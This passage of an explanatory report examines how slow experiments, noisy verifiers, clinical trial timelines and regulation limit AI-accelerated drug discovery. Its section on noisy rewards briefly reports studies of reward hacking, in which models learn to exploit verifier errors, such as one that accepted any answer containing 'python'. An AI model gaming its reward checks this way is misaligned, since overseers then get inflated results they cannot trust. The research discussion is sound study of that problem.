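However, experiments run at the same time usually share a batch of animals, a technician and a season. Schenk and colleagues found that repeats tended to vary more when printed in sequence than when printed simultaneously, probably because conditions drifted. Simultaneous repeats can therefore look more reliable than they are. A team with slow experiments can avoid this problem by having several laboratories run them at the same time.

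Checking hypotheses involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier example, retesting only the 125 positive findings takes 875 fewer experiments than repeating all 1,000 at the start, but it adds another wait.

A false result early in a project does the most damage, because later rounds build on it. If the mouse team's first result is wrong and nobody notices until the start of the fifth round, rounds two through four are wasted and the team loses 18 weeks. The team could repeat the first experiment while it runs the second, and then it would lose only six weeks if the repeat disagreed.

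Irreproducible results did far more harm in research on ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. According to *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested more than 100 potential drugs that had reportedly slowed the disease in mice, and none worked. Eight of them had gone on to fail in clinical trials involving thousands of people. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (2026) recommends a confirmatory study in several laboratories before a drug enters clinical trials. This adds weeks or months, a short wait compared with a trial that lasts years.

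### What noisy rewards do to training

An AI trained on experimental results receives their errors as rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. For random errors, the useful signal shrinks by a factor called J:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

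If both rates equal p, J is 1 − 2p, the same factor by which noise shrank the gap between the two compounds. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that a model keeps improving as long as J is above 0, stops improving at 0 and gets worse below it. Their programming experiments showed the same pattern. In the theory, a model trained with J above 0 eventually becomes as good as one trained with perfect rewards.

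The extra training rounds take little time in software but a long time in a laboratory. At a J of 0.5, a model learns roughly half as fast, so one that needed ten six-week rounds would need about twenty, even if each round were large enough to average out chance variation. Gupta and Joshi note that when the amount of training is fixed, random errors can also lower the final accuracy.

Models can still learn despite a lot of random error in their rewards. In one experiment in the review, trainers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. But another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

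Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. When a verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct verifier. The sticky DNA strands in Google's aptamer project could have had a similar effect if the researchers had rewarded binding without also testing the strands against other proteins.

Batch differences, such as a plate that reads too high, can either cancel out or distort the reward. They cancel out in training methods that compare each attempt with the average of its group, but only if the whole group is on the same plate. If trainers spread the group over several plates, the model is rewarded for attempts that happened to be on a plate that reads too high.

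Wrong answers in stored data are harmful too. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that a model trained on wrong answers did 8–10% worse on mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers. Earlier studies had suggested that models learn almost as well from wrong answers, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier data were correct. Zhu and Kang removed these before training. They also found that ordinary human errors in a set of database questions reduced performance by 5–12%. None of the improved training algorithms they tried made up for the bad data, so training a model on published findings without checking them is risky.

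Occasional rewards from a reliable verifier can help. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, using a perfect verifier at every tenth update turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing a complete collapse required using one at every second update. In drug research, the reliable verifier may be a trial that takes years, so trainers would do better to find the flaw in the quick assay before the model learns to exploit it.

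## How much faster can clinical trials become?

The most reliable verifier in medicine is a clinical trial, and a new drug normally has to pass several in a row. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in perhaps a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands more, and a regulator then reviews the evidence. The US trade group BIO and its partners published these averages for 2011–2020 in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021):

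| Stage | Average duration | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% |
| Whole process | 10.5 years | 8% |

*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an earlier BIO analysis that found Phase 2 to be the hardest stage in every disease area. Psychiatric drugs did worst at this stage, with only 24% moving on.

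The phases run in sequence to protect patients and save money. If companies started every Phase 3 trial alongside Phase 2, about seven in ten of those Phase 3 trials would be testing a drug that was about to fail Phase 2.

### Where the time goes

Running a trial involves setting it up, recruiting patients, treating and following them, and analysing the results. In the United States, a company must also file an application, called an IND, with the FDA before it gives a new drug to people. The FDA has 30 days to respond, but the longer waits come before and after. *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US Department of Health and Human Services, says that companies file an average of 380 days after they ask the FDA for an advisory meeting. They spend much of that time on tests and manufacturing, some of which the FDA doesn't require at this stage. After the 30 days, ethics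 reviews and contracts with hospitals can take up to another 13 months before the first patient joins.

The IQVIA Institute thinks recruitment offers the most room for improvement. If ten hospitals each recruit two patients a month, finding 1,000 patients takes more than four years. A hundred hospitals could do it in five months, but each one needs a contract and trained staff. HHS cites a finding that fewer than 5% of cancer patients receive treatment in a trial, although more than 70% would be willing to.

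Companies also pause between trials to study the results, raise money and plan the next one. Better organisation could shorten all of these waits. Follow-up is different because its length depends on how often patients have the outcome the trial measures.

### How many events does a trial need?

Suppose a trial tests whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo. What matters statistically is the number of heart attacks, or events, rather than the number of patients. A standard formula gives the number required:

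events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln hazard ratio)²

The hazard ratio is the rate of heart attacks on the drug divided by the rate on placebo, so it is 0.75 for a drug that cuts the rate by 25%. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 1.28 gives the trial a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. The formula gives about 508 heart attacks. The table shows how long a trial would take to reach that number if 2% of its patients had a heart attack each year.

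| Reduction in heart attacks | Events needed | Wait with 10,000 patients | Wait with 50,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 3,790 | 24 years | 4 years |
| 25% | 508 | 2½ years | 6 months |
| 50% | 88 | 5 months | 1 month |

These waits are for a trial in which every patient joins on the same day. Patients actually join gradually, which changes how much time a faster trial saves. The next table shows the timeline, in months, of a hypothetical trial of the drug that cuts heart attacks by 25%.

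| Stage | Ordinary trial | Faster administration | Faster administration and 50,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Recruitment | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Follow-up after the last patient joins | 21 | 28 | 3 |
| Analysis | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Review | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 64 | 44 | 19 |

Recruiting patients faster saves 12 months but lengthens follow-up by seven, so the trial ends five months sooner. The trial needs about 25,000 patient-years of observation, and with faster recruitment, patients have accumulated fewer of these by the time recruitment ends.

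Enrolling five times as many patients greatly shortens a trial if the drug acts immediately, but many drugs don't. Statins, for example, prevent fewer heart attacks in the first year than in later ones, so a six-month trial of 50,000 people could underestimate their benefit or miss it entirely.

Large trials are also expensive. Phase 3 osteoporosis trials with 10,000–16,000 participants cost between $500 million and $1 billion, according to *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, an essay by Teslo, a fellow at Renaissance Philanthropy. At that price per person, a trial with 50,000 participants would cost around $3 billion.

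### How did the COVID-19 trials finish in months?

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech first tested their vaccines in people in April and began the main trial on 27 July. They announced on 9 November that the vaccine worked, and Britain authorised it on 2 December, less than 11 months after the genome appeared.

The companies overlapped the phases, governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived. Infections also accumulated quickly because the trial enrolled more than 43,000 people during a fast-moving epidemic, and the vaccine's large effect made it easier to detect. Of the 170 cases in the final analysis, 162 were in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. The FDA still wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the participants.

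The RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for COVID-19 patients in British hospitals, enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020. On 16 June, its investigators reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths. Of the patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of those who had usual care.

RECOVERY was fast because it was simple. Doctors across the National Health Service could enroll patients with short forms, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. The comparison of about 6,400 patients included nearly 1,600 deaths. If only 2% of those patients had died each year, it would have taken about 14 years to record that many deaths.

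Both trials show how much time good organisation can save, but few diseases produce events this quickly. RECOVERY could also skip early-phase testing of dexamethasone because doctors had used the drug for decades.

### Trials that adapt, and trials that infect volunteers

An adaptive trial changes as results come in, following rules set in advance. It might drop a dose that isn't working, or move straight from Phase 2 to Phase 3. A platform trial, such as RECOVERY, tests several drugs under one plan, and researchers can add or drop drugs while it runs.

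Drug trials that share a comparison group need fewer patients. Four separate trials, each with 100 people on a drug and 100 on placebo, need 800 people, while a platform trial that tests all four drugs against one placebo group of 100 needs 500. If hospitals can recruit 20 patients a month, recruitment takes 25 months instead of 40.

*Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a combined Phase 2 and 3 trial of one drug takes 37 months (about 3.1 years), based on the record of a trial platform for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. The two phases typically take 6.7 years in sequence. The paper notes that combining the phases can save time even without a platform.

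Adaptation works best when results arrive during recruitment. If a trial recruits everyone within a year and the outcome takes two years to measure, the first results arrive after recruitment has ended, too late to adapt. Another problem in long-running platform trials is that patients who received a placebo two years ago may have had different care from those who join today, so comparing the two groups can be misleading.

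Human challenge trials avoid the wait for infections by deliberately exposing volunteers to a disease. In 2016 the FDA approved a cholera vaccine, Vaxchora, largely because it protected volunteers who drank cholera bacteria. About 90% were protected ten days after vaccination and 80% after three months.

Researchers can deliberately infect volunteers only when they can treat the disease or keep the risk very low. They mostly use young, healthy adults, who may respond differently from frail patients. They also have to prepare and test the infectious material first. Britain's COVID-19 challenge study infected its first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the country authorised a vaccine. The method can't be used for diseases such as cancer or dementia, which researchers cannot ethically cause.

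### Are rules or biology the bigger obstacle?

Amodei speculated in an interview that better AI-designed drugs would cut clinical trials to about a year. In an essay responding to the interview, Teslo argues that this confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. A company with an excellent drug still has to sign contracts, satisfy regulators, find patients and follow them.

Osteoporosis is Teslo's best example of how large, slow trials can hold back drug development even when predictions are good. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, and 83.7% of Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because fractures are infrequent and a trial has to follow thousands of people for three to five years.

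Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. The event formula supports this argument. A trial of a drug that halves the rate of heart attacks needs 88 events, about a sixth as many as a trial of one that cuts the rate by a quarter. A higher chance of success also makes overlapping the phases less wasteful. If 80% of drugs passed Phase 2, a company that started Phase 3 before Phase 2 ended would waste the money 20% of the time instead of 70%.

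So drug quality and trial speed are more closely linked than Teslo suggests. But a one-year trial requires a large, early effect on an outcome that occurs often, plus hospitals and regulators that move quickly. The osteoporosis trials show that a high success rate alone doesn't ensure these conditions.

Teslo also argues that AI models learn about drugs mostly from data on cells and animals, and need more data from people to predict human results well. Small early trials could supply this data, so delays in starting them slow the development of both AI models and drugs. Teslo recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the regulator only has to be notified.

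Estimates of how much time this saves are rough. Teslo, relying on informal interviews, says Australian sites start dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones. HHS says Australian trials can begin within 70 days of a final protocol, but its source is a 2016 paper from Novotech, a company that sells trial services there.

### What regulators changed in 2026

The US government has adopted much of this diagnosis. Karim Mikhail, a senior FDA official, wrote in the agency's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States and nine months in China. The FDA has published clearer requirements for first human trials and expects them to save companies 6 to 12 months of unnecessary work.

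On 15 September, the FDA (2026) opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the agency reviews each part as it is finished. The deadline to join the pilot was 30 October, so there are no results yet. The agency is also considering a rule under which a single ethics board would review a trial for all its hospitals.

These reforms mostly shorten the time before a trial starts. Much of the time saved would come before the first human dose, and that part would not reduce the ten-year median for clinical development.

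For later trials, the FDA has revised its draft guidance to explain when one large trial, with supporting evidence, can replace the traditional two. The change may save less time than it appears to, since more than half of the 49 new medicines in 2020 already relied on a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive. And if a company would have run two trials at the same time, dropping one saves money and requires fewer patients but doesn't make the other finish sooner.

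The most ambitious programme is SURPASS, which HHS launched on 30 September through ARPA-H, its agency for high-risk research (HHS, 2026). *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* (Owens, 2026) reports that SURPASS will fund teams for five years to develop trials without separate phases, analyse data while a trial is running, and automate administration. The programme's manager, Daria Fedyukina, sees no reason why it can't halve timelines or cut costs tenfold. *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials* (Jensen, 2026) describes the aim as replacing a series of disconnected trials with continuous learning.

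Halving the timeline is plausible for some drugs, given the ALS platform's figures, but for now it is a target. Doctors for America, an organisation of physicians, objects in *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) that using computer predictions in place of human comparison patients, or enrolling fewer people, could hide harms until a drug is in wide use. The group wants the government to publish its standards for validating the computer models and to require independent review.

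### What has AI measurably changed?

The clearest evidence concerns finding patients. In *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models*, Unlu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 4,500 potential participants in a heart failure trial to have their medical records searched by staff either with an AI tool or by hand. Staff enrolled 35 patients from the AI-assisted group and 19 from the manual group.

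If AI doubled the speed of recruitment, the time saved would depend on the kind of trial. In the ordinary heart attack trial above, recruitment would take nine months instead of 18, but the trial would finish only four and a half months sooner because it would still need 508 events. A trial that follows each patient for a fixed six months would finish the full nine months sooner.

It is harder to judge how much faster analysis can become. In April 2026, the FDA announced two trials that send it results and safety signals in real time. Nobody has yet shown that this shortens development, as Schell points out in *Washington's Clinical Trial Alphabet Soup*. Companies and academics have asked the agency to set specific goals and metrics for a planned pilot of AI in early trials, according to RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

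Drug development as a whole has not sped up so far. IQVIA's figures for total development time were 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). This is only weak evidence that AI can't speed up development, since a drug that finished in 2025 after ten years had gone through most of its trials before today's models existed. Any improvement in early trials will take years to show up fully in total development times.

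### Harms and benefits that take years to appear

Some harms are too rare for ordinary trials to detect reliably. If a drug causes a dangerous reaction in one person in 100,000, a trial that gives it to 20,000 people has only an 18% chance of seeing even one case. About 300,000 people would have to take the drug to raise that chance to 95%. Regulators can approve a drug earlier and keep monitoring it, but doctors then discover the harm in ordinary patients.

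Larger trials can find rare harms sooner if those harms appear quickly, but they can't make a slow disease progress faster. Teslo notes that to show a drug slows ageing, researchers might have to follow large numbers of people for decades, unless they can validate an earlier measurement as a substitute for the final outcome.

Delayed harms are even harder to detect, because researchers may not know what to look for. Starting in the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women a synthetic hormone called diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were in their teens or early twenties when diagnosed. Even a trial with a million mothers in 1950 could not have revealed those cancers by 1955, because the daughters would still have been young children.

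## How much would the remaining delays slow AI-driven discovery?

Suppose a drug takes five years to reach its first clinical trial and another seven to get through trials and review. If AI made the first part 100 times faster, it would take 18 days, but patients would still wait just over seven years for the drug. The whole process would be only 1.7 times as fast. The general formula, known as Amdahl's law, comes from computing:

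speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f / s)

Here f is the share of the total time that AI speeds up (5/12 in this case), and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If s is 100, AI would have to speed up about 91% of the process, including most of the time in trials, to make the whole process ten times as fast.

The formula leaves out the drugs that fail. According to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023), a drug that enters Phase 1 has a 9–14% chance of approval. If AI raised that chance from 10% to 30%, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield three times as many approvals, even if no trial were shorter.

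If fewer drugs fail, the first treatment for a disease can also arrive sooner. Suppose there are enough patients to test three drugs at a time, and each set of trials takes seven years. If each drug has a 10% chance of success, each set has a 27% chance of producing a treatment, and the average wait for the first treatment is about 26 years. If each drug has a 30% chance, the chance per set rises to 66% and the average wait falls to about 11 years.

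Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) describes how researchers used a model of drug development to compare equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate. Raising clinical success, especially around Phase 2, helped most. But based on the BIO averages given earlier, even if every drug passed Phase 2, the overall success rate would rise only from 8% to 27%, so reaching 30% would take progress in other phases too.

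### How have AI-designed drugs done so far?

The most closely watched example is rentosertib, a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used generative AI to find the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule that blocks it. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was too short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer.

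Insilico reported taking about 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the molecule. Nobody ran the same project without AI, so the time saved is uncertain. The Phase 3 trial, with about 320 patients in China, began in September 2026 and should have its main results around October 2029. Each patient is treated for only a year, so about two of those three years will be spent on recruitment, analysis and other work.

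No AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. In two Phase 3 trials, 69–71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13% on placebo. The FDA should decide early in 2027, about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound. Nimbus used machine learning together with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds, but its research president rejects the description "first AI-approved drug".

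Most of the other candidates are at an earlier stage. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, cites a 2026 analysis that counted 117 AI-enabled drugs in human trials. Sixty had completed Phase 1, and only eight had completed Phase 2. Some have failed or stalled. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that Verge Genomics' ALS drug did not get past an early trial. Fortune (2025) reports that Recursion shelved three drugs to cut costs.

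In *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (2026), the pharmaceutical scientist David Pearlman cites a 2024 Boston Consulting Group analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed Phase 1, well above the usual rate. About 40% passed Phase 2, which Pearlman considers normal, though the sample was small. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a drug, so AI may have become better at designing tolerable drugs but not at choosing targets that matter to patients.

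Based on BIO's average success rates, raising Phase 1 success to 85% and changing nothing else would increase overall success from 8% to 13%. Reaching 30% overall would then require 67% of drugs to pass Phase 2, more than twice the industry average.

### What would a tenfold speed-up require?

Amodei is no less optimistic than he was in his 2024 essay. *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes a post of 15 August 2026 in which he said it would be possible to cure most human disease in about 5–10 years. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also conceded that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises, though he saw "early glimmers" of results.

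Amodei's forecast leaves little time for trials. A drug that spends seven years in trials and review must enter trials by August 2029 to win approval by August 2036. The forecast therefore depends on faster trials as well as better drugs. In a June policy essay, Amodei called for the FDA to approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

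The table shows what different changes would achieve. It starts with the twelve-year drug process above and assumes that hospitals can begin testing ten new drugs a year, of which 10% succeed.

| Change | Time per drug | Approvals per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 years | 1 |
| Work before trials becomes 100 times faster | 7.05 years | 1 |
| Companies propose three times as many drugs | 12 years, plus any wait for a trial | 1 |
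| Success rate rises to 30% | 12 years | 3 |
| Trials and review take two years | 7 years | 1 |
| Faster early work, 30% success and two-year trials together | 2.05 years | 3 |

With all three improvements, each drug arrives almost six times as fast, and three times as many win approval. Even if every drug succeeded, ten trial places a year could produce only ten approvals a year. A tenfold increase in medical progress would therefore probably need either more trial places or drugs that help patients much more.

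Very effective drugs could provide both. In the earlier heart attack example, the trial of the more effective drug needed about a sixth as many events, so the same number of patients could support roughly six times as many trials of such drugs.

### How much of the work can AI speed up?

The biologist Ran Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that AI currently speeds up the wrong part of research. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Much of the remaining time is spent breeding mice, getting permits, recruiting volunteers and waiting for grants, which take 12–18 months.

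Blekhman's best example is Capable, a start-up that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. It did this by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby. He concludes that the speed-up came from reorganising the laboratory. But the example suggests that biology caused less of the original wait than people might think, at least for effects that show up within a day.

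Amodei answers that AI should do almost everything a biologist does, including directing experiments and inventing new methods. If AI sped up the work that takes half of a project's time by a factor of 100, the project would finish about twice as fast, or about nine times as fast if that work took 90% of the time. Amodei and Blekhman disagree mainly about how large that share could become, and how soon. Blekhman expects large gains eventually, once institutions change.

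Investors are divided too. In Primack and Rychlewski (2026), *AI is not yet driving drug development*, Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners predicts that AI will fundamentally disrupt the industry once it has more biological data and regulators move faster. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital fears that AI will only help with tasks such as statistics and writing submissions, and that the hard work of setting up trials at hundreds of sites will stay largely the same. Venture capitalists have invested more than $40 billion in AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got past Phase 2.

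### More candidates for the same patients

In an October 2026 essay summarised by Pearlman, the biotech investor Bruce Booth expects AI to make the industry less productive for the next three to five years, although he believes in its long-term value. AI lets small teams design drugs that once required large research departments, but it works best on targets that scientists already understand. Booth counts more than 100 drug programmes worldwide for each of the eight most popular targets, and he expects companies to compete for trial patients, safety testing and manufacturing capacity.

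The sequencing of the human genome is a precedent. In 2001, Lehman Brothers and McKinsey predicted that it would lead drug companies to pursue poorly understood targets, with more failures and higher costs. The industry's productivity later declined, although that doesn't prove sequencing was the cause.

Suppose companies propose 30 drugs a year and hospitals can test ten. If every drug waited its turn, 100 would be waiting after five years, enough to fill the next ten years of trials. In practice, companies would abandon many of the waiting drugs. If they chose the ten to test at random, they would still get one approval a year, but the extra candidates would be valuable if companies could identify the most promising third.

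Booth's forecast therefore depends on how well companies can predict which drugs will work. He worries mainly about returns on investment, and accepts that the competition may give patients better drugs. Formation Bio's *Uneven Frontiers* likewise expects drug candidates to become abundant while clinical development remains the bottleneck. The company has a stake in this view because it has built its strategy around clinical development.

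### Could robots make trial and error cheap enough?

The journalist Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects biology to advance by "industrializing trial-and-error experimentation". He adapts the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that AI progressed most when researchers stopped building in their own knowledge and relied on more computing power. In his version, robots with dexterous hands would handle mice and slice tissue around the clock, and AI would use the results to plan the next experiments.

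Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that fulfilling Amodei's 2024 forecast would require much faster experiments and better data. It looks for ways to achieve both in research on cells, but does not cover animal tests or clinical trials.

Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research. They can repeat the same movements, but the work requires constant adjustment to faint signals. Better AI could help, but robots also need better hands.

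The benefit of even excellent robots depends on what they measure. In the earlier example of screening compounds in mice, testing ten times as many compounds made success in people only about 50% more likely. A similar improvement in the drugs entering trials would raise approvals from one a year to about 1.5. Cheap experiments would help most if researchers used them to build models that predict human results better.

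### How far can theory replace experiments?

Amodei expects AI to produce many treatments that "work really well out of the blue". If AI understood a disease well enough, researchers could skip most failed attempts and use trials mainly to confirm that treatments work.

Pearlman doubts that anyone understands the body well enough for this, and cites torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug designed to raise HDL, or "good", cholesterol. It raised HDL by 72% in its main trial, but patients who took it died at a 58% higher rate than those on placebo, and the trial stopped early. The drug also activated an unrelated hormonal pathway. A better theory might have predicted that effect, but only if someone had already measured the pathway's response to similar molecules or knew to look for it.

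Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that even an AI that can learn efficiently from few examples needs some relevant ones to have been recorded. He thinks the lack of such data would prevent AI models confined to a data centre from working out how to cure Alzheimer's. His argument is weaker for an AI that can order experiments to fill the gaps it finds, though that AI would still have to wait for the results.

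The total delay to AI-driven discovery depends on how many discoveries must come one after another. Amodei estimates that biology makes about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, and that these discoveries account for more than half of its progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

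His example of a late discovery is CRISPR. Scientists had known about this part of bacterial DNA since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. Some of that time went to necessary steps, such as showing in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. If the essential work had consisted of ten six-month rounds, better ideas could have cut the 25 years to five. Any further reduction would have required shortening the rounds or finding a way to skip some.

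This may explain why Amodei, in a passage quoted by the computing engineer Glenn Lockwood, is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5–10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Running more projects in parallel could produce the first result, but the second would require each chain of experiments to finish much sooner.

### Which fields would speed up most?

Suppose people take two weeks to plan and interpret each round of experiments, and AI does this instantly. The table applies this assumption to experiments described earlier.

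| Experiment | Length of one round without planning | Speed-up from instant planning | Rounds possible in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme engineering without living cells | 9 hours | 38 times | 9,700 |
| Searching DNA databases | 21 hours | 17 times | 4,200 |
| Enzyme engineering in bacteria | 1 week | 3 times | 520 |
| A mouse tumour study | 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 87 |
| A crop with one season a year | 1 year | None, if planning fits between seasons | 10 |
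| A mouse lifespan study | Just over 2 years | 1.02 times | 4 |
| The Minnesota grassland experiment | 20 years | Almost none | 0 |

These figures assume that machines never break down and supplies never run out, which was far from true of the nine-hour enzyme system. Still, in fast fields an AI can make and correct thousands of mistakes within a few years, so delays would matter much less than the cost of the experiments and the quality of the measurements.

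Ageing research is at the other extreme. Kimmel points out that researchers can't practically scale up measurements of primate lifespan. Even promising early signs would take years to check. Studies of many chronic diseases, and of ecological changes that take a decade to appear, have the same problem.

Feedback delays often vary within a field, depending on what people want the product to do. Chemists can measure a new catalyst's yield after a one-hour reaction, but if a factory needs the catalyst to last three years, they also need a reliable way to test its durability. A company could engineer an enzyme for washing powder within weeks, but an enzyme that doctors inject into patients would have to go through clinical trials.
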